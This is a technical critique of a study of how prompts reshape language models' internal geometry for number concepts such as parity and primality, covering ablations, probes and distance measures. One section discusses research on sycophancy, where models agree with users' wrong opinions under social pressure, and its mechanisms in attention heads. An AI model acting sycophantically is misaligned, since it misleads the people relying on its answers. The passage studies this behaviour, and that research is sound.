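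For primality, the cross-class value is −0.12, which is closer to zero than the value for parity. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the irregular spacing of the primes, which they say prevents the model from finding one direction that separates them. But only 46 of the numbers from 1 to 200 are prime, so unless the researchers balanced the classes, the average displacement is much closer to the mean of the non-primes. After subtracting it, the mean of the non-primes lies at 23% of the distance between the class means from zero, and the mean of the primes at 77%. Most same-class pairs are then pairs of non-primes with little class-specific displacement left. This would lower the same-class average and bring the cross-class average closer to zero even if a single direction separated the primes perfectly.

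### Correlations and identities

The equation $U_{sim} = \lambda S_{base} + k$ holds for any data, so the correlations in the table are the only evidence for a linear trend.

These correlations are substantial, but the method may produce part of them. Each innovation direction is at right angles to a number's original direction, so similar starting points can produce similar innovation directions even if the pushes are unrelated to the numbers. A suitable baseline would assign the pushes to the numbers at random and recalculate the correlations. The pairs are also not independent, since each of the 200 numbers appears in 199 of the 19,900 pairs.

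Zhang and colleagues say that the same-class pairs for magnitude adhere tightly to the line $U_{sim} = S_{base}$, their baseline for an isometric change, based on a correlation of 0.84. But a correlation can't show this, because it would be just as high if the points lay around a line with half the slope or a line 0.3 lower.

They also report that the inner product of a number's original direction and its innovation direction is around $10^{-7}$, which they take as definitive proof that the decomposition is robust. The Gram–Schmidt step makes the two directions orthogonal by construction, and $10^{-7}$ is about the size of the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. The result confirms that the code works, but any model and prompt would have produced it.

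### A linear feature can break isometry

Suppose the parity prompt moves even numbers one way along a new direction and odd numbers the other way, as in the earlier example with a third axis. This breaks isometry, but it also makes parity a direction, as we would expect under the linear representation hypothesis.

Such a push would produce the class pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. On its own, it would give a $U_{sim}$ of 1 within classes and −1 between them, and other pushes that vary from number to number would bring these values closer together. The averages are therefore consistent with one parity direction plus some variation, without tearing or folding of the space.

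Zhang and colleagues say that researchers should stop "searching for perfect linear subspaces" and instead study how models reshape their geometry from task to task. Their data don't support giving up that search, because probes and steering vectors for parity don't need the distances between concepts to stay the same.

Many methods do depend on distances. If someone groups concepts by their nearest neighbours under one prompt and assumes that the groups hold under another, a new parity direction could make the groups wrong. The assumption that context moves concepts rigidly would then have failed, even though the new direction is linear. The innovation directions also contain more than one axis. The 42% that varies within the classes may or may not be a linear function of the original activations, and the averages can't show which.

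A feature can also be linear when the change of context is not. Suppose the neutral activations of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally spaced on a straight line and encode only size. Every affine map keeps them equally spaced on a line, so none can move 2 and 4 to one side and 3 and 5 to the other. If a parity prompt separates them this way, it has changed the activations non-linearly, even though parity is a linear direction afterwards. But if the neutral activations already contain a small parity component, a linear stretch along that component is enough to separate them.

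There are some signs that models already encode parity on neutral prompts. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that models represent numbers with wave-like codes that stay consistent across contexts and change only slightly from layer to layer. If one of those waves repeats every two numbers, it encodes parity directly. *The Representational Geometry of Number* found a parity direction almost at right angles to size, but it found this in sentences about parity, so the result doesn't establish whether models also encode parity on neutral prompts. One could test this by training a parity probe on half of the neutral activations and evaluating it on the other half.

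### The number or the answer?

Zhang and colleagues describe the activations they measure as representations of number concepts. But the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the output, has to determine the next word, and the two prompts require different words. The measured change may therefore be from "about to produce 3" to "about to produce *odd*", which could happen without the model altering its representation of 3 anywhere else.

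When they compared digits with words, the specific displacements had a similarity of 0.82, from which they infer that the displacements act on an abstract concept and not on the input token. The similarity is evidence against an effect of spelling. But "3" and "three" also lead to the same answer, so the displacements would also be similar if they mostly represented the answer the model is about to give.

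The changes from layer to layer are consistent with both readings. Zhang and colleagues describe three phases. In the early layers, $U_{sim}$ is low and the classes barely differ, apart from an early difference for magnitude, which they attribute to the visible form of the number. Deeper in the model, the same-class average rises and the cross-class average falls to a minimum, at layer 19 for magnitude, 24 for parity and 21 for primality. Near the output, the cross-class average rises back towards zero while the same-class average levels off. They interpret the minimum as the point where most of the separation between classes happens, and they connect the final rise with alignment to the vocabulary.

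Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, found a similar sequence in other classification tasks and traced it to the answer words. They gave seven Llama and Gemma models a text to classify, usually after eight worked examples, and recorded the activation at the last token. They measured separability by training a linear classifier on some activations and testing it on others. They measured alignment by how much of the separation between the classes lay along the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors, such as those for "positive" and "negative".

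Separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment stayed low at first and rose sharply in later layers. Without examples in the prompt, the classes were almost as separable, but the models were far less accurate because the separation pointed in the wrong direction for the output. In the last few layers the trend partly reversed, as content related to the labels decreased and unrelated content returned.

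The sequence Yang and colleagues found could also explain the minimum in cross-class $U_{sim}$. As the activations turn towards the answer words, odd and even numbers are pushed in opposite directions, and these directions become less opposed when unrelated content returns near the output. The match is loose, because Yang and colleagues used different tasks and models, and their sequence was much weaker without worked examples. They also found that linear separation comes before the alignment with the answer words. If numbers behave the same way, the model could sort them by parity several layers before the minimum, and the minimum would reflect preparation of the answer more than the sorting.

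Changing the answer words would help separate the two. One prompt could ask for "A" if the number is even and "B" if it is odd, and a second prompt could swap the letters. The swap would reverse the pushes that follow the answer but not those that follow parity. In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the labels in their examples with symbols such as @ and #, and the late rise in alignment became much smaller.

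Another option is to remove the answer from the activations before measuring them. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes a suitable decomposition, which splits the residual stream into four orthogonal parts. The first part lies along the direction of the token that the model finally predicts, and this direction is the same at every layer. If $U_{sim}$ still differed between the classes after the directions for "odd" and "even" were removed, the upcoming answer could not fully explain the difference.

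Recording activations at the number itself, as Hu, Niu and Varma did, also reduces the answer's influence. The question then has to come before the number, because a model like Qwen2.5 can use only earlier text when it processes a token.

### Social pressure

Under the social-pressure prompt, $U_{sim}$ is 0.35 within classes and 0.32 between them, so the pushes hardly depend on parity. Zhang and colleagues call this "manifold entanglement" and offer it as a geometric explanation of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. They argue that pressure from the prompt prevents the model from pushing odd and even numbers in opposing directions, so the classes become indistinguishable and the model goes along with what it has been told. They suggest that developers could make models more robust by adding a term to the training objective that forces such concepts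 apart.

The same paper also mentions a simpler explanation: the social-pressure prompt is not a logical task and has little to do with mathematical concepts, so the model has no reason to sort the numbers. If so, the averages don't show a failure, and any other prompt that doesn't require sorting, such as a request to put the number in a sentence, should give the same averages. Zhang and colleagues would need a control prompt of this kind to show that pressure had an effect of its own.

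The paper would also need to connect the geometry with the model's behavior. A natural way to do this is to compare numbers for which the model answered wrongly under the pressure with numbers for which it still answered correctly. The paper doesn't report this comparison or how often the pressure led to a wrong answer.

It may not have done so often. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by adding a wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Claims of expertise, such as being a professor, changed this rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Agreement was consistently lower when the prompt attributed the opinion to other people ("They believe...") than when it attributed it to the user ("I believe..."). A prompt about what a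 professor believes therefore uses the weaker of the two forms, and the professor's expertise adds little.

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study by two of them for the idea that social pressure captures the model's attention. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) defines two quantities from the scores that a model gives to a true and a false answer. The first is how much the pressure raises the false answer's score, and the second is how far the true answer was ahead without pressure. Zhang and Chen propose that the model complies when the first exceeds the second. If the pressure leaves the true answer's score unchanged, this is just the condition for the false answer to win, so it describes compliance without explaining it. The two quantities would still be useful in the number experiment, because calculating them for each number would show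 whether the classes are less separate where the pressure is more effective.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence for a different mechanism in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They used questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong after the user stated a wrong one. One layer at a time, they replaced the activation at the last token with the activation from the run without the opinion, and checked whether the model answered correctly again. As a control, they swapped the letters of two answer options, which changes the correct letter without social pressure.

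In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the replacement had almost no effect on the letter-swapped prompts before layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer. On the prompts with an opinion, it began to restore the right answer from about layer 12. So information about the opinion reaches the last token several layers before retrieval begins, and then biases it. A small set of early attention heads carries this information. When Chen and colleagues disabled those heads, most of the sycophancy disappeared, but accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. In the Mistral and Gemma models they tested, the information was spread over more heads.

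The later heads, which retrieve the answer, strongly encoded whichever answer the model went on to give. This was the correct answer when there was no opinion and the wrong one when there was an opinion. If the number experiment works in the same way, the lack of separation between odd and even numbers just before the output could be a result of sycophancy rather than its cause. A model that agrees with the professor about every number is about to output the same word for 2 and 3, even if it distinguished them well a few layers earlier.

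Some of Wang and colleagues' evidence is closer to Zhang and colleagues' account. Wang and colleagues found that a stated opinion prevented Llama from forming a strong preference for the correct answer in its later layers, so the model did not first settle on the right answer and then abandon it. But it did form a preference for the wrong answer, so it could still tell the options apart. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also treats sycophancy as something that linear directions in certain attention heads can capture and steer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it comes from a failure to separate concepts.

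## Whether class boundaries form along specific directions

The averages in the number experiments show that a parity prompt shifts the activations for odd and even numbers differently, but not whether the model uses that difference to answer. Researchers test this by ablation, in which they remove a direction from the activations while the model runs and see what it can no longer do.

### How to test a direction

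A unit vector $\hat w$ might represent a distinction such as odd versus even. As in the Gram–Schmidt step, we can split every activation $h$ into a part along $\hat w$, with coefficient $\langle h,\hat w\rangle$, and a part perpendicular to it.

A researcher first checks on held-out examples that $\langle h,\hat w\rangle$ separates the two classes, then replaces it with the same constant for every input and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the direction, the classes should overlap, and the model should lose its ability to tell them apart but keep its other abilities. A change of the same size in a random direction should do much less damage.

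A direction can separate two classes even if the model doesn't use it. For example, suppose the activations are $(1, s, 1)$ for even numbers and $(-1, s, -1)$ for odd ones, where $s$ is the number's size, and the model computes its answer from the first coordinate only. A probe on the third coordinate would classify every number correctly, but removing that coordinate wouldn't change any of the model's answers.

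### The parity ablation

Zhang and colleagues computed one vector for each class, $v_{label}$, from the specific displacements. They don't give a formula for it, but their notation suggests the average over the numbers in the class. While the model worked on a parity prompt, they subtracted from each activation the vector for that number's class:

$$x_{patched} = x - v_{label}.$$

In a second version, they subtracted only the part of the class vector at right angles to the activation:

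$$x_{patched} = x - v^\perp, \qquad v^\perp = v_{label} - \langle v_{label},\hat x\rangle\,\hat x.$$

Accuracy on parity fell from 100% to 38.57%. $U_{sim}$ for cross-class pairs, which had been mostly negative, became positive again and overlapped with the values for same-class pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that classification depends on the opposing pushes.

They also report that the two formulas' results had a similarity above 0.98. We expect this whenever the class vector is short compared with the activation. For example, with $x = (10, 0)$ and $v_{label} = (1, 2)$, the formulas give (9, −2) and (10, −2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

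The change in $U_{sim}$ follows mostly from arithmetic. If $v_{label}$ is the class average, subtracting it makes the specific displacements in each class average zero, so their average inner product between the classes is exactly zero. We can estimate the new $U_{sim}$ from the earlier shares for parity, 17% common to all numbers and 41% along the class axis. Removing that axis and rescaling the rest gives 0.17/0.59, or about 0.29, for both kinds of pair. This estimate is in the positive range where the pairs ended up, so the geometric half of the test was almost certain to pass.

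The fall in accuracy is a real result about the model, but its meaning depends on where the subtraction took place. If Zhang and colleagues subtracted the vectors where they had measured the activations, just before the final normalisation, only that step and a linear readout remained. Leaving the normalisation aside, let $w$ be the readout for "even" against "odd". The average difference in score between even and odd numbers under the parity prompt is

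$$w^\top(\bar x'_{even}-\bar x'_{odd}) = w^\top(\bar x_{even}-\bar x_{odd}) + w^\top(v_{even}-v_{odd}),$$

where $\bar x'$ and $\bar x$ are the class averages under the parity and neutral prompts. The ablation removes the last term. What remains is the difference under the neutral prompt, where the model was about to repeat a number and had no reason to prefer "even" for even numbers. A large loss of accuracy was therefore likely for any model that had answered correctly. It confirms that the final activation contains the answer, but not how the model worked the answer out, or that the distances between numbers had to change on the way.

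### True labels, chance level and missing controls

The vector that Zhang and colleagues subtract depends on whether the number is odd or even, so the procedure uses the correct answer. Subtracting it can push a number to the wrong side of the boundary rather than only erase the distinction between odd and even.

Suppose the model gives five even numbers scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 2.0 for "even" against "odd", and answers "even" whenever the score is positive. All five answers are right, and the average score is 1.0. The ablation subtracts this average, leaving −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and 1.0, so four of the five answers become wrong. In this example, accuracy after the ablation is the share of numbers that scored above their class average, which can be well below 50% when a few high scores raise the average. Setting all five scores to zero would instead have left the model with no basis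 for choosing between "even" and "odd".

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call 38.57% chance level, but in their results they call it "sub-random" and try to explain why the model does worse than guessing. They suggest that without the class vectors, the model has to rely on the similarity between neighbours such as 2 and 3, which is misleading about parity. But a score that changes gradually with a number's size would give the same answer for long runs of consecutive numbers. Each run contains about as many odd numbers as even, so accuracy would be near 50%.

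Whether 38.57% is below chance depends on the number of items, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. If there were at most 200 items, the score must be 27 out of 70 or 54 out of 140. A model that guessed with even odds would land at least this far from 50% about 7% of the time with 70 items, but only about 1% of the time with 140. Zhang and colleagues kept only numbers that the model could classify, so the classes may be unequal in size and chance level may not be 50%. If 27 of 70 numbers were even, a model that always answered "even" would score 38.57%.

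They don't report a control with a random vector of the same length. They anticipate the objection that they had merely damaged the activations, and reply that the change was targeted because the cross-class pairs moved back among the same-class pairs instead of scattering. But subtracting the class averages produces that movement arithmetically, whether or not the model uses those averages.

A random vector would be a minimal control. In thousands of dimensions, it would be nearly orthogonal to the readout, so it would probably do little harm at the last layer, and finding a larger effect for the odd–even axis would not prove much. A more informative test would remove the odd–even axis from every activation in the same way, without using the labels, and several layers earlier. It would also be useful to check whether the model could still tell if a number was greater than 100.

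Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation is coarse. They can't trace its effect on particular attention heads or MLP layers, or rule out non-linear side effects in parts of the activation they didn't observe. They also note that class boundaries are sharper for numbers than for most concepts in ordinary language.

### Erasing a concept without using the answer

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out what successfully removing a concept should achieve. They divided the activation space into a concept subspace and its orthogonal complement. To find the concept subspace, they used LEACE, an existing method for removing the information a linear classifier could use to predict the concept. LEACE needs labelled examples to find the subspace, but then applies the same projection to every activation.

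They tested whether a verb is singular or plural ("walks" or "walk") in GPT-2 and Llama 2, and whether a French adjective is masculine or feminine in a French GPT-2. The concept subspace had one dimension in each case. They used four measures, each of which would ideally be 1. (Estimates can come out slightly higher.)

| Measure | What it compares | Verb number, GPT-2 | Verb number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
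|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | share of the information about the concept that disappears when only the complement is left | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | share of the information about the concept that the concept subspace holds by itself | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | share of the other information about the next word that is absent from the concept subspace | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
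| Stability | share of the other information about the next word that the complement keeps | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

For verb number, removing one dimension eliminated about three-quarters of the information and did almost no other damage. But that dimension alone held only about half of the information. Guerner and colleagues couldn't determine whether the direction found with LEACE was slightly wrong or the models encode part of the concept non-linearly.

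Correlations between concepts make such measurements difficult. If a text used "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, anyone who knew which verb came next would also know its number. Erasing all information about number would then require erasing the verb's identity. To avoid this, Guerner and colleagues combined the concept part of one activation with the complement of another, chosen independently, and measured the information in these artificial activations. Primality raises the same problem in the number experiments, because every prime except 2 is odd. A vector for primes against non-primes would probably include part of any parity direction, and subtracting it could impair both tasks.

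Guerner and colleagues also replaced the concept part with one from a context that required the other verb form. Both models then chose the form that matched the new part almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct one. The replacement failed for French gender, which the researchers attribute to the weakness of the French model. The verb-number result is better evidence of a usable direction than a fall in accuracy, since many kinds of damage can lower accuracy but few will make a model give a specific different answer.

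*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) describes a similar test for the size of numbers. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the number the model would output, then added the probe's direction to the activations, with the same strength whatever the correct answer. The model gave a larger number than before in up to 73% of cases, far more often than in the paper's "null intervention" baseline. Intervening at layers 14 to 19 worked best.

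### Directions for truth

True and false statements are another pair of classes that researchers try to separate with a single direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models and took each probe's weight vector as the truth direction. The simplest statements were like "The city of Paris is in France". Harder ones required counting how many cities in a list belong to a country, or checking arithmetic with up to three operations. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

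In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained to tell true from false in simple statements about cities was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0, so it ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. The probe had separated the classes using a feature that reverses when a sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, probes trained on the simple statements also worked on the negated ones.

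A probe trained on statements listing two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on harder statements listing five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82 on them, so the activations did contain linear information about whether those statements were true, but along a different direction.

The prompt also affected the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost orthogonal to those for the bare statements. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the original ones. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright", the directions changed, though less than with the real question. Part of the change may therefore come from the model preparing to answer, which could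 also explain the class differences in the number experiments.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in the activations lies along the truth direction. At layer 25, it was 29.3% for two facts joined by "and", 17.0% for single facts and 1.0% for arithmetic with one operation, and averaged 7.5% over all nine tasks. Yet correct and incorrect examples of this arithmetic separated clearly along their truth direction.

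These percentages show that a class boundary can form with little effect on distances overall. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen activations is twice their total variance, so a direction with 1% of the variance contributes 1% of the average squared distance. If a prompt added such a direction and changed nothing else, typical distances would grow by about half a percent. A direction with 29.3% of the variance would increase them by about 19%. A model can therefore sort its inputs along a direction while the overall arrangement stays close to isometric. However, a pair that began very close together, as 2 and 3 may have done, could still move much farther apart in relative terms.

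The 1% may understate the difference between the classes, because a probe tends to give little weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, even if the class averages also differ along those directions. The 1% also isn't comparable with the 41% for parity, which is a share of the rescaled innovation directions, not of the activations.

Poulis and colleagues did not relate the truth directions to the models' answers, so their results show where the classes separate but not whether the models use that separation.

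### The same classes after further training

Two classes can also remain distinguishable after the direction that separates them is gone. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) studied 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024-dimensional activations. A single direction, the difference between the two class averages, separated the groups with 99.75% accuracy, the same as a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions.

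Nabi then compared this model with a publicly available version trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from the better ones. The groups remained perfectly separable by AUROC, but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.45. The activations had also moved, with an average cosine of about 0.49 between the two models' final-layer activations for the same question.

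This is evidence that the direction changed, but not that the distances did, since rotating the whole activation space would have changed the direction in the same way without changing any distances. The same applies to the effect of prompts on truth directions.

It isn't clear that the direction represents the difference between reasoning and recall. Nabi reports that a classifier using only the words in each question reached 96% accuracy, so vocabulary alone nearly separates the groups. Question length alone gave 65%, and a probe trained on random labels gave 49%. The study did not ablate the direction. The GRPO version came from elsewhere, so other differences between the two models may also have affected the comparison.

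### Removing whole groups of directions

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* uses its four-part decomposition to extend the removal test from single directions to blocks of directions. The method sets aside the direction of the predicted token, then finds the directions in which activations vary most across prompts. A leading block contains up to 12 of these, a second block contains up to 16 from what is left, and a remainder contains the other thousands of dimensions. The blocks are orthogonal, so changing one doesn't alter the others at that layer.

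In ten models, the experiment applied a random rotation within one block at every generation step, about 70% of the way through the layers. The prompts were openings of short narratives. Rotating the leading block changed the first generated token for 64.0% of prompts and changed the kind of response in 42.3% of outputs, for example from continuing a story to giving advice about writing. For the second block, these figures were 28.2% and 8.8%. Rotating 12 randomly chosen dimensions changed the kind of response in only 1.5% of outputs.

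The parity ablation lacks this type of control. However, the control matches only the number of dimensions, not the size of the change. Twelve random dimensions out of 4,096 contain about 0.3% of an activation's squared length on average. The leading block usually contains more, so rotating it moves the activation farther, which may explain some of the difference in behaviour.

In a further experiment, the researcher rotated the leading block only once, at an early layer, which turned that part of the activation by about 102 degrees on average. By the second-to-last layer, it was back within two degrees of its original direction in the seven models with a conventional architecture. An ablation at an early layer can therefore have little effect on the answer even when the model uses the direction, because later layers undo the change. No later layers can undo an ablation made just before the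 output, which is another reason to be careful with the 38.57%.

Choosing directions by how much the activations vary could also miss a class boundary. The truth direction for simple arithmetic accounted for only 1% of the variance, so it might well fall outside the chosen directions. In the experiment with short-answer prompts, the direction of the predicted token was about 84 degrees from the main axes of variation, though random directions in such large spaces are also nearly orthogonal.

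### Parity before any task

A parity prompt could separate odd from even numbers by a linear stretch if the activations already contained a parity direction. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction in the embeddings of number tokens, before any layer has processed them.

Earlier work had found that number embeddings contain repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Researchers detect these with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. For period 2 and $N$ numbers with embeddings $e(n)$, it gives

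$$F_{1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}(-1)^n e(n) = \frac{\sqrt N}{2}\,(\mu_{even}-\mu_{odd}),$$

where $\mu_{even}$ and $\mu_{odd}$ are the average embeddings of the two classes. A spike at period 2 therefore means that the averages are far apart, but the classes may still overlap.

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear probe to do better than chance. A simplified version of their construction puts each even number $2m$ at position $Bm$ on a line and the next odd number at $Bm + 1$. The class averages differ by 1 for any $B$. If $B$ is 0.1, the numbers 0 to 3 are at 0, 1, 0.1 and 1.1, and a threshold of 0.5 separates odd from even. If $B$ is 10, they are at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and no single threshold separates odd from even.

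What matters for a probe is the distance between the class averages compared with the spread within the classes. For a direction $v$, that comparison is

$$\frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v},$$

where $S_B$ describes the variation between the class averages and $S_W$ the variation within the classes. Any invertible linear map of the embeddings leaves the largest possible value of this ratio unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the choice of inner product. The size of a Fourier spike does.

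Fu and colleagues compared architectures by training models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and testing their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. A linear probe for parity, tested on numbers left out of its training, scored 96 with a transformer on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With two classes of equal size, that is 98% accuracy. The score was 95 with a Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of recurrent network, but at chance with an LSTM, an older kind. The LSTM had the same spikes, and its signal at period 10 was even stronger than the transformer's, but its largest ratio of between-class to within-class variation was about a hundred times smaller.

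The spikes come from how often each number appears in text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, the spikes remained, but the accuracy of the transformer's probe fell to chance. The model needs information about which words and other numbers occur near each number to learn separable classes. In large pretrained models, with up to 671 billion parameters, probes for parity were nearly perfectly accurate, including for numbers that the tokenizer splits into several pieces.

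These results make it less likely that a parity prompt has to create the distinction between 2 and 3. But an embedding is only the starting vector at the number's own position, while Zhang and colleagues recorded activations just before the model's output. Attention layers would have to carry the parity information there, and the embedding experiments don't test whether they do under a neutral prompt.

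A model also doesn't need a linear parity direction at every stage of a task that involves parity. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied language models trained to follow a series of permutations, or reorderings, of a few objects. A permutation is even or odd depending on the number of swaps needed to produce it. In some of the models, a linear probe could recover this parity from fairly early layers. Three objects have six possible orders, and these models placed the three even ones in one plane and the three odd ones in another. In other models, the parity probe succeeded only at the final layer or not at all, although probes for the order itself improved with depth in all of them. The order can be linearly readable even when parity is not. For example, if six points are evenly spaced around a circle, alternating between odd and even, a linear readout can pick out each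 point, but no straight line separates the odd ones from the even ones.

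## How much distances change with context in other experiments

Zhang and colleagues didn't publish a direct comparison of the distances between numbers under the neutral and parity prompts. Other researchers have studied how context changes the arrangement of words, dates, questions and small graphs. Their results range from a nearly rigid shift to a complete rearrangement. They also used different measures, some of which can't detect a change in distance.

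### Measures of a change in distance

Suppose we have the activations of the same concepts under two prompts. For concepts $i$ and $j$, the stretch

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\|h'_i-h'_j\|}{\|h_i-h_j\|}$$

is their new distance divided by their old one. Under an isometry every stretch is 1, and under a similarity map they all equal the same scale factor. The largest and smallest stretch therefore show how far a change departs from either kind of map. One badly measured pair can determine these extremes, so researchers usually prefer measures that use all the pairs.

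One option is to list the distances between concepts under each of two prompts and correlate the lists. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. A rank correlation doesn't change if the representations are rotated, shifted or uniformly rescaled, but it also doesn't change under any distortion that leaves the distances in the same order. For example, if a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 becomes one with sides 3, 4 and 6, the rank correlation is still 1.

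*The Representational Geometry of Number* compared tasks with a stricter measure, the Procrustes residual. This is the share of the total squared spread that the best similarity map leaves unexplained. If the fit doesn't allow rescaling, the residual is 0 only for an isometry.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products. Subtract the average activation from every concept, compute the inner product of each pair of concepts under each prompt, and take the cosine between the two sets of results. With the centred activations in the rows of $X$ and $Y$, this is

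$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Directions with large variance dominate CKA, so a prompt could add a class boundary along a direction with 1% of the variance, like the truth direction for simple arithmetic, and hardly lower the CKA.

A layer's Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, so a tiny change $\delta$ in the input becomes $J\delta$ in the output. The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which $J$ stretches a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all 1, the layer is a local isometry, and if they are all equal, it is a local similarity map. Eigenvalues can't replace singular values here. For example, the shear that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x+y,\;y)$ changes distances even though both its eigenvalues are 1, and its singular values are 1.62 and 0.62.

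The table applies each measure to the made-up prompt that multiplies the parity coordinate of the numbers 2 to 5 by ten.

| Measure | Value for an isometry | What it ignores | Value for the tenfold stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest stretch between pairs | 1 and 1 | rotation, shift | 1 and 7.1 |
| Rank correlation of distances | 1 | rotation, shift, scale, any change that keeps the order | 0 |
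| Procrustes residual, with rescaling | 0 | rotation, shift, scale | 0.51 |
| CKA | 1 | rotation, shift, scale | 0.42 |
| Singular values of the Jacobian | all 1 | rotation, shift | 1 and 10 |

The largest stretch between pairs is 7.1 instead of 10 because no two of these numbers differ only in parity.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the late layers, the angle between two activations reflected how similar the resulting predictions were, while the lengths of the activations carried information about the context that didn't determine the prediction. A test based on Euclidean distance may therefore pick up differences in length that don't affect the next word.

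### A different displacement for each word

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* is the largest study of how context moves individual concepts. It covers 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. All are base models, trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. To measure displacements, the researchers used about 1,000 English words. The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five other prompts asked the model to think of the word's conceptual category, its sensory properties, a typical situation involving it, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. Every prompt ended with the word, so the model had already processed the framing when it got there. The researchers recorded the activation at the word, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the model's depth.

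The 7–15% range for the leading component's share comes from four of the models. The researchers rescaled each displacement to length 1 and found the principal components of the covariance. They conclude that no single vector can describe the effect of context. But covariance measures variation around the average, so it leaves out any shift common to all the words, however large.

Another of their statistics suggests that the shared shift is in fact large. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees from the average. At 38 degrees, about 60% of a displacement's squared length lies along the average direction, and at 50 degrees, about 40%. The rest of each framing's effect differs from word to word.

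The individual part was correlated with properties of the word. Words with many close neighbours in meaning, as estimated from older word embeddings, moved less relative to the length of their original activation (rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). Concrete words such as "carpet" stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones such as "belief" (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are consistent over four models and three depths but modest, and the strongest accounts for only about 17% of the variance in the ranks. Concreteness was even more weakly related to the size of the movement, and that relation changed from negative at a quarter of the depth to positive at three-quarters.

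The researchers then asked whether the pattern of displacements carries over from one model to another. They hid a fifth of the words and predicted how each hidden word $w$ would move in a target model $B$ by averaging the displacements $\phi_B$ of the other words:

$$\hat\phi_B(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_A(w,j)\,\phi_B(j)}{\sum_j |s_A(w,j)|}.$$

The weight $s_A(w,j)$ is the cosine between the displacements of $w$ and $j$ in a source model $A$. If "river" and "lake" move alike in the source model, for example, the prediction for "river" in the target model relies heavily on how "lake" moves there. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source and Llama, Ministral and Gemma models as targets, the predicted displacement lengths correlated with the real ones. The predicted directions also resembled the real ones after the researchers subtracted the average displacement. When they shuffled the weights, both the correlation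 in length and the similarity in direction fell to about zero.

Models can share this structure even if context changes the distances within each model. Suppose one model's activations are a rotated copy of another's under every prompt. The displacements are then rotated copies too, so the CKA between the models is 1 for both positions and displacements. Both models could still stretch the parity axis tenfold when the prompt changes, which would make the CKA between the two prompts 0.42 within either model.

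The paper uses CKA only to compare models with each other. When both models had the same context, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models over most of their depth. The researchers suggest that concepts are stable because the relations among them stay consistent, but their evidence is for consistency between models. The paper also shows that context changes the positions of words, and that the displacements differ in direction and size. It doesn't test whether the distances between words changed, which the researchers could do by comparing the tables of inner products for two framings in the same model.

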